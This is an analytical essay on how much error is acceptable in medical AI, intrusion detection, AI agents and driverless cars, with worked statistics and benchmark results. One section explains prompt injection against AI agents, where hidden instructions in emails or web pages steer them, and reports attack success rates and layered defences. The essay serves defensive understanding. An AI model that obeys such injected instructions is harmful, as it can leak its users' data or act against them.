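Guidance for the standard splits the probability of harm into two parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blood sugar meter gives a badly wrong reading once in 10,000 uses, and one in 100 of those readings leads a patient to inject a harmful dose of insulin. The probability of harm is then one in a million per reading. One company might accept that risk and another might not, and both could comply with the standard. A patient who takes four readings a day would run a risk of about one in 700 each year, so a company has to consider how often people use the device when it sets its criteria.

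This flexibility makes sense because the same standard covers bandages, pacemakers and radiotherapy machines. A risk that is acceptable in a treatment for advanced cancer would be unacceptable in a thermometer. However, the manufacturer decides what risk is acceptable and also profits from the device. Regulators and outside auditors check that decision. European law, for example, requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

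As in aviation, manufacturers can seldom estimate a failure rate for software. The first edition of IEC 62304 (2006), the companion standard for medical software, required manufacturers to assume that the software would fail and to match the rigour of development to the severity of the injury that could result.

### Testing medical advice for harm

A system that gives open-ended medical advice has no simple sensitivity or specificity, because one answer may contain a dozen recommendations and leave out several others. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues developed a benchmark that grades each recommendation by the harm it could do, and they substantially expanded the study in 2026.

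The researchers selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists for advice. They changed details to protect patients' privacy. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an irrelevant item in the medical history. Together with the original cases, this gave 1,100 tasks.

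Language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, which the researchers condensed to 4,249. Three doctors rated every action. An action could count as severely harmful to take, or severely harmful to leave out, only if all three gave it the most extreme rating. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead more slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction.

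Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Their main analysis covered 20 of the models and all four tools. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse when irrelevant details changed.

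Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any system tested. This comparison gives medicine a measure of the potential harm from not using the machine, which aviation lacks. But few patients have to choose between a chatbot and no care. If a doctor would have handled the case well, a chatbot's advice may leave the patient worse off even when it is better than doing nothing.

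### From potential harm to injured patients

The worst system's rate of 24.6% is the share of cases in which someone who followed its answer exactly, and did nothing else, would have made at least one error that the specialists considered potentially severe. No patient received the advice, and the figure does not measure how many patients using the system would suffer severe harm. To estimate an injury rate, researchers would also need to know how often doctors or patients follow the advice, how often they notice what is missing, and how often such an error causes injury. If, hypothetically, half the errors reached patients and one in ten of those caused injury, the injury rate would be about 1.2%.

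Some features of the grading make the systems look worse than they are. An automated grader often marked an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange routinely. Requiring all three doctors to agree on a severe rating, however, makes the systems look better than they are. The cases were also written questions about patients who were mostly not in immediate danger, so the rates may not apply to emergency departments or hospital wards. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, notes in its supplement that most studies comparing models with doctors use simulated or tidied-up cases, and so do not establish safety in real patient care.

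Unlike its severe-harm rate, NOHARM's main score is useful mainly for comparing systems. It combines the share of recommended actions that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate error eight times. The researchers chose these weights because they produced stable rankings, not because patients or doctors judged one severe harm to be as bad as 24 mild ones, so the weights are different from the harm values in the threshold formula. The score therefore cannot show whether any system is safe enough.

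### Doctors with and without the model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors in general fields such as family medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors scored higher with access to AI, but still below leading models working alone.

One reason is that the doctors who consulted the model barely used it, sending an average of 1.8 messages per case. Many also left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's own, which suggests that the doctors and the model overlooked different things. Similarly, models' answers improved more when a different company's model reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own.

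The comparison with doctors probably makes the models look better than they are. A busy doctor may not write down routine advice on when to come back, even if told to be thorough, while a language model can easily include it. The finding that access to AI helped is stronger, because the same doctors worked under all three conditions. Doctors who actually used AI had a larger advantage over those who didn't, but they may also have been more diligent or had easier cases.

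### Newer scores

Several companies have since claimed first place on NOHARM. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Doximity's assistant, Ask, had outranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, repeated the claim in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*. AMBOSS, which makes a rival tool, also says it ranked first. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe-harm rates among the four clinical tools they tested, so the order of the leading tools means little. In November, Medscape announced in PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework* that it had scored 88.6%, against 86.2% for its nearest rival. That is presumably the benchmark's main score, which would not mean that the other 11.4% of answers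 were dangerous.

A different test suggests that omissions remain common in newer general models. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models question a simulated patient, order examinations and record a diagnosis in 333 cases written by clinicians. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases but completed every required step in only 29.4%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4% and 24.3%. In a trial on 50 of the cases, removing the limit on the number of steps raised the completion rate from 34% to 38% for Claude Opus 5 and from 28% to 36% for GPT-6 Astra. The test is harsh, since a model fails the whole case if it omits one question, even if the patient had already volunteered the answer. It also doesn't grade omissions by severity, so a low score may reflect many trivial gaps or a few dangerous ones.

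Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* comes closer to the threshold formula because it gives each kind of error a weight. Models decide which of 900 simulated patients need prompt attention, and a complete miss counts as seven times as bad as a needless escalation. Under those weights, a model should escalate any patient with more than a 12.5% chance of serious illness. According to the company's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models, while one model did worse than a rule that escalates everyone. That rule is hard to beat here because 640 of the 900 patients, or 71%, are serious cases. In a clinic where one patient in 100 was seriously ill, escalating everyone would produce 99 needless escalations per 100 patients, while escalating nobody would produce one miss, which counts as much as seven needless escalations.

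## How cybersecurity sets limits when attackers choose the inputs

Attacks on a computer network are far rarer than illness in a clinic, so false alarms are a worse problem for the people who watch for attacks than for doctors. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), calculated how much worse for a hypothetical office with a couple of dozen users. The office's computers log a million events a day. There are two attacks a day, and each leaves traces in about ten events, so about 20 of the million events belong to an attack.

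Suppose the office runs an intrusion detection system, a program that checks every event and raises an alert if one looks like part of an attack. With invented but flattering figures, it detects 99% of the attack events and gives a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20 true alerts
- 999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in 500 is real, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. Someone who expects most alerts to be real commits the base-rate fallacy, which means considering only a detector's accuracy and ignoring what share of events are attacks.

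For half the alerts to be real, there must be as many false ones as true ones. If f is the false-alarm rate, then

999,980 × f = 19.8, so f ≈ 0.00002

That is 2 in 100,000 events, which is 500 times lower than 1% and about the same as the base rate. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every attack event would add only one true alert every five days and would not reduce the 10,000 false alerts a day. Axelsson calculated that with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of alerts would be real if the system detected every attack event, and 58% would still be real if it detected only 70% of them.

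The required false-alarm rate depends on what each verdict covers. If the system instead gave one verdict per user per day, a 1% false-alarm rate among 24 users would mean about one false alarm every four days. But the verdict might come hours after the attack, and some attacks never show up in any user's activity.

### How many false alarms people will tolerate

The target that half of alerts be real comes from the limits of the people who read them. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, for example, 10,000 alerts would occupy more than 200 analysts for a full working day. At 2 false alarms per 100,000 events, there would be about 40 alerts, which one analyst could just about handle in a day.

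Alert fatigue sets in when people have seen so many false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously. The University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture warns that staff may ignore a system that raises too many false alarms, or switch it off. Axelsson suspected that even if only half of all alarms were false, that would be too many. He found no experiments on computer security staff and relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, so the exact tolerance is uncertain. He also cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

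Few detectors of the time came close to the target. The best of those that looked for signatures, meaning known patterns of attack, nearly met it, but signature detectors caught far fewer attacks that their designers had not seen. Others flagged anything unusual, which can reveal new attacks, but their false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the problem remained and that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate must be.

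Some researchers accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attacks that misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. The detector gave far more false alarms than its developers expected, but they argued against tuning it to give fewer because it would then miss more attacks. They preferred to have analysts sift through the alerts. This makes sense if a missed attack would do great harm and there are enough analysts. With too few analysts, a real attack can be detected and still go unnoticed because nobody reads the alert.

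The threshold formula from medicine shows why a firm might tolerate different error rates for different responses. Suppose stopping an attack saves £99,000 and an analyst's check costs £10. On cost alone, an alert is worth checking if the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the system can also block suspicious programs automatically, and blocking a legitimate one, such as the payroll software on payday, costs £1,000. Blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 100. The firm should therefore require much stronger evidence to block a program than to ask an analyst to check it.

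AI companies face the same choice with filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's account of how it tested the model, says that the filters meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking will also block some harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors.

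### Error budgets

Security software can also do damage by making a service unavailable, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Organisations often set limits on unavailability in "nines". Three nines means a service works 99.9% of the time, or for 99.9% of requests.

| Target | Permitted downtime in 30 days | Permitted failures per million requests |
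|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

Engineers call the permitted failures an error budget. A team with a 99.9% uptime target may use its 43 minutes of monthly downtime on risky updates. If the budget runs out early, the team postpones further changes until the next month. The team doesn't aim for zero failures, because that would mean never changing anything, including code that needs a security fix.

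An error budget can also limit how often a security filter wrongly blocks requests. If a service with a 99.9% target counts these blocks as failures, a filter that blocks one legitimate request in a thousand uses up the budget. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would use ten times the budget.

An error budget works when failures are interchangeable and fairly mild. If a thousand people have to reload a page, the team can make up for it with fewer failures the next month, but it can't do that for a thousand leaked medical records. An error budget is also of little use for a service under attack, because past failures are a poor guide to how often someone can cause new ones on purpose.

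### An attacker looks for the input that fails

Unlike bad weather acting on an aircraft, an attacker searches for the weakest part of a program. An attacker who can set a computer's clock, for example, can make software that mishandles 29 February fail every day. A program that fails on one input in a billion is very reliable if inputs arrive at random, but anyone who finds that input can use it again and again. The average error rate therefore doesn't measure the probability of harm when an attacker chooses the inputs.

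Park, in *AI Safety Under Uncertainty*, notes that AI-written code may be harmless in normal use but break dangerously when someone feeds it crafted inputs. Code with this weakness can pass ordinary tests. Formal proofs can rule out some kinds of failing input, but most software has no such proof, so its defenders have to rely on filters that work only most of the time.

Suppose a filter lets through a fraction p of attacks, and an attacker makes k independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

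1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. To keep the chance at 1% over 100 attempts, the filter would have to stop 99.99% of attacks.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. If an attacker repeats an attack against a program that always responds the same way, the hundredth attempt will end like the first. Attempts that look different may also be nearly the same. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of test attacks may contain one attack many times.

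The formula can overestimate the share of systems an attacker will break into when some are more vulnerable than others. If nine of ten systems are immune and the tenth lets through 10% of attacks, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker will almost certainly have broken into the tenth system, which is 10% of the systems rather than the 63% the formula predicts from the average. The formula can also give too low an estimate, since an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts.

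### AI agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. It receives both its user's instructions and the material it works on as text, and may confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or document for an agent to follow. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant such an attack could extract data without the user doing anything.

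Companies now publish how often these attacks succeed, sometimes for both one attempt and many, so readers can check the formula. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, Anthropic reported on an automated attacker that improves its attacks as it goes. In coding tasks, the attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10% with 200. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the same model on strong attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The last column of the table applies the formula to the success rate per attempt.

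| Model and task | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10% | 45% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
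| Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.3% | 200 | 77.5% | Almost 100% | Anthropic |

The formula's estimates are roughly right for 10 or 15 attempts but much too high for 100 or 200, probably because some of the test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Against Fable 5.1, for instance, the attacker succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios and failed 200 times in each of the other nine. The tests differ too much for the table to rank the models.

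On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which covers 37 scenarios, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 24% to 53% for most models from other companies. This is progress, but a fixed set of attacks measures only how well a model resists those attacks. When Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 in the 40 coding scenarios rose from 9% to 57%, and the attacker succeeded in 38 of them. The model was the same in both tests, so the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model.

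Anthropic considers the stronger test unrealistically generous to the attacker, who trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers seldom know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may give them away. This objection is reasonable for an attack on one particular company, but Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and so doesn't need repeated attempts at any one of them.

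TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent reads. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% figure is weak evidence of how the model would do against an unfamiliar attacker. Cross gives the failure rates of the newer GPT-6 Sol as 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for hidden ones. The rate for hidden attacks matters more for an agent that reads emails from other people.

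### Is a 99% defence worth having?

The formula suggests that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is a failure, because a patient attacker will probably get past it. Anthropic's own measurements give this view some support. The company adds prompt injection probes, which inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. But they gave little protection against an attacker with 200 attempts, since the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36.

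Defenders reply that they can combine a filter with other safeguards. If two filters each let through 1% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 passes both, and an attacker with 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% against one filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a layered approach that combines training, isolated test environments, filters and monitoring. Anthropic pairs its probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. In a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 29 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and none succeeded with them. However, Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, and the attackers could not adapt them to the two filters.

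As with the two flight computers that shared a power supply, layers help less if something links their failures. A layer that guards against one danger can even increase exposure to another, as happened with Fable 5.1. When a filter against misuse for hacking blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the system may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, all the successful attacks came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success.

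Filters are also more useful if someone acts on their alarms. An attacker who makes 100 attempts against a 99% filter will set it off about 99 times. If the defender locks attackers out after the third alarm, the attacker's chance of getting through falls from 63% to about 3%. But false alarms would lock out legitimate users too. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a user who makes 300 requests a day would set off three alarms a day on average. It is also hard to lock out an attacker who has merely left a hidden instruction on a public web page.

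Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage a successful attack can do, however likely the attack is to succeed. Anthropic notes that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed, so removing either ability removes much of the danger. Suppose an agent can pay bills, but a person must approve further payments once £50 has been spent, so each successful attack can steal at most £50. A hundred attacks could then steal up to £5,000 without a filter, or up to £50 on average with a filter that stops 99% of them. If the agent could instead empty an account holding £1 million, an average of one attack in a hundred would still get past the filter, and that one could take the full £1 million.

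Known harm from prompt injection has so far been modest. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still ranks it as the greatest security risk for applications built on language models. The small number of incidents may mean that layered defences work, or that few agents yet have access to anything worth stealing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved. If so, companies should assume that some attacks will succeed when they decide what an agent may do.

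## Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

Aviation allows one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, regardless of how well a person would do the same job. When a machine takes over driving or reading X-rays, however, human error rates are an obvious comparison. Regulators have to decide which people to compare the machine with and whether matching them is enough.

### Average drivers and careful ones

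The least demanding standard compares a machine with the average practitioner. In driving, that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful drivers do 90% of the driving and have one injury crash per million miles, while careless and impaired drivers do the other 10% and have eleven per million. The average is two per million miles. A driverless car with a rate of 1.5 would be safer than the average, but a careful driver who switched to it would face 50% more risk.

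Britain has chosen a higher standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same comparison. The Law Commissions, which advised on the British law, also considered requiring vehicles to match a driver who never causes an accident, or only to be safer than the average driver.

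Nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, points out that there are no good figures for how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The department therefore describes the standard in terms of behaviour. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and operating only within the vehicle's design limits. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

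This approach lets regulators test a vehicle before it has driven millions of miles. But a driving test works for people partly because someone who can handle the situations in the test can usually handle similar ones. A machine might pass and then fail in a situation the examiners didn't think to include.

A regulator could instead require machines to be better than people by a stated factor. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says driverless taxis must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Taken literally, even one order of magnitude would mean 90% fewer crashes. In Britain, some people suggested requiring automated vehicles to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest drivers' record. The department decided against a numerical target because trials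 would produce too little data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive only after the vehicles are in use.

An absolute limit avoids the comparison with people. Aviation uses such limits, and so did the FDA for the eye-screening system IDx-DR, which had to detect more than 85% of cases however well doctors did. An absolute limit also stays the same from place to place, while a standard based on people varies with the local drivers and roads. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, compared with 6.71 and 1.95 for human drivers. Its cars therefore look 90% safer than people in San Francisco but only 71% safer in Phoenix, even though the cars crash less often in Phoenix. This is partly fair, since dense city streets are harder to drive on, but a machine can also look good because the local drivers are bad.

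### What people say they would accept

Surveys in medicine have found that people want machines to make fewer mistakes than professionals do. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues sent a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public responded. In one scenario, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need a referral, and catches 84 of 100 emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer only 50.

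Respondents gave a maximum for each kind of error, but those answers don't show how many needless referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. A doctor needs that ratio to set a treatment threshold.

A smaller Danish poll had found a similar gap. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Copenhagen hospital started using AI to look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The AI got the first patient wrong, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. At a morning meeting in the radiology department, they asked staff what error rate they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. In earlier research, human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases and the algorithm had been wrong in 13%, so neither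 would have met the limit staff set for AI.

Only 45 people answered both questions, and the researchers excluded one who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap, with average acceptable error rates of about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked Australian dermatologists how an AI's error rate should compare with their profession's. They received 122 replies, a response rate of 16.2%.

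| Required standard | AI that helps a dermatologist diagnose | AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| As good as the best | 30.3% | 23.0% |
| Better than the average | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| As good as the average | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| As good as the worst | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

Just over half of respondents wanted a diagnostic aid to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, a standard that almost every dermatologist would fail. Respondents were less strict about AI used by non-specialists for screening, even though a non-specialist is less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. This makes sense if they were considering how well each user would do without the tool. A dermatologist gains little from the advice of a weaker colleague, whereas a nurse could benefit from a tool only as good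 as an average specialist.

Interviews give some idea of why people are stricter with machines. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, participants found a radiologist's missed cancer easier to accept because to err is human, and most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes. However, one researcher quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of such studies, felt "filled with doom" when a system's accuracy was really good, presumably because it suggested a flaw in the test.

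These answers are weak evidence of what people would choose in practice, because survey respondents give up nothing by asking for a strict standard. A patient who wants an AI to catch every emergency might accept one that catches 95% if the alternative were a long wait for a nurse who catches 84%. People may also misjudge what is achievable. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a representative German survey in which people thought that algorithms for credit scoring and for predicting reoffending made fewer errors than they do, and the error levels they would accept were lower still.

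People's answers also depend on how researchers explain the standard. In workshops for the British government, people were more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Even a perfect survey would measure only which rule people want, and that may not be the rule that prevents the most harm.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

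Driverless taxis provide the best evidence so far of how a machine compares with people at a dangerous everyday task. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had roughly 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 calculated for human drivers. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

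Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because people never report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the cars crashed slightly more often than people.

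IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

Whether Waymo's record is good enough depends on the standard. Its cars are clearly safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. Their injury crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than the human rate, which is less than a tenfold improvement, but their serious crash rate is about 19 times lower. They may well be safer than careful and competent drivers too, but the company's comparison can't show that because it includes all drivers. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

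The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo had driven too little on freeways to include them. But the incidents that led California to restrict Waymo's cars in November 2026 happened on freeways. In May, the cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

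On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua reports that the company then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets. Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Because nobody was hurt, these incidents would not have affected Waymo's injury statistics even if they had happened on surface streets. The regulator was concerned about the hazard. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), it cited repeated entries into zones where people were working, which continued after Waymo tried to fix the problem. Under Britain's draft principles, both kinds of incident would also be failures, whatever the crash rate, because vehicles would have to obey temporary restrictions at roadworks and respond safely to emergency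 services.

A state can suspend the licence of a person who keeps driving into construction zones, but no state bans all human drivers because some of them do it. Waymo's fleet resembles a single driver in this respect, because its cars run the same company's software. Nobody yet knows whether the ban prevents injuries. Some passengers who would have taken a driverless car on the freeway will now travel with a human driver, and nobody has published a comparison of how safe the two are there.

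Reimer also warns that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a record built up over years may not describe the current version. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. To judge whether its cars are safe enough, Waymo uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't treat the crash comparison as proof.

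### Reasons to expect more of a machine

A machine can repeat an error far more often than any individual, but this alone does not justify requiring a lower error rate from it. Software that misses a tenth of cancers might serve a whole country, and so harm far more patients than one radiologist who misses the same share. But if it replaces a thousand radiologists who each miss a tenth, the number of missed cancers doesn't change.

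Scale matters more if many copies fail at once, a worry two of the Swedish women raised about AI in mammography. It also matters if the machine adds to an activity instead of replacing people. But at Waymo's injury crash rate, each mile taken over from a human driver would have to create roughly 4.6 extra miles of driving before total injury crashes rose.

Another argument for a stricter standard is that nobody can punish a machine, whereas a court can disqualify a reckless driver and a hospital can dismiss a careless doctor. But requiring a lower error rate would not give victims anyone to hold responsible. The law can do that by making a company answerable for its machine's behaviour, as Britain plans to do for each authorised self-driving vehicle. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people also forgive co-workers more easily than machines because they know and like them.

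Machines may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. A cyclist knows to watch for drivers who are looking at their phones, but a road worker may not expect a car to drive into a closed lane. On the other hand, a driverless car never gets drunk or falls asleep. A fair comparison has to count the familiar errors that a machine prevents as well as the strange ones it introduces, and weigh both by the harm they do. If a machine's errors were on average twice as harmful as a person's, it would need to make half as many to be as safe. That would justify a stricter limit on its error rate, but not a requirement that it make no errors.

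The British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable provides a better reason to require more than human performance. Under that rule, if a driverless car already matches careful drivers but a cheap software change would halve its crash rate, the company should make the change. Human performance is then the minimum, and the cost of further improvement determines how much better the machine must be.

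### The cost of waiting

If a machine is already safer than the people it would replace, more people die when its release is delayed. According to Waymo's summary, *The Enemy of Good*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, found that releasing driverless cars when they are only marginally safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo runs driverless cars and so has an interest in that conclusion, but a simple example shows how it can be true.

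Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer than those drivers are available now, and cars that are 90% safer will be available in ten years. Replacing every human driver with the first cars immediately, rather than waiting for the better ones, would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the ten years. In practice, the cars would replace drivers gradually, so the benefit would be smaller.

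Whether an early release saves lives overall depends largely on how it affects later progress. Experience on the road might help engineers develop the better cars sooner, but a terrible crash might turn the public against driverless cars in general. In this example, the better cars would save 900 lives a year. If a backlash kept all driverless cars off the road for more than about 13 months after the better ones were ready, more people would die as a result than the early release had saved.

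The argument also depends on knowing that the first cars are 10% safer. Establishing such a small difference takes a very large number of miles. A regulator who insists on a much lower measured crash rate may therefore only want to be confident that the cars are safer at all.

The British government accepted a version of the argument against delay. Some people told the Department for Transport that "careful and competent" was too low a standard for self-driving vehicles. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the draft international rules would probably delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. However, it also cites research by DG Cities, which found that raising the standard above that of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

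A regulator can apply a strict standard and lose fewer of a machine's benefits by restricting only the use that causes concern. California's ban did not cover surface streets, the source of all the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, so people could still benefit there while the company worked on its freeway driving.

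## How much testing it takes to show a very low error rate

A limit on errors is of little use unless someone can check that a system meets it. The obvious check is to run the system many times and count the failures. Many runs without a failure make a high failure rate unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on p, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

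(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

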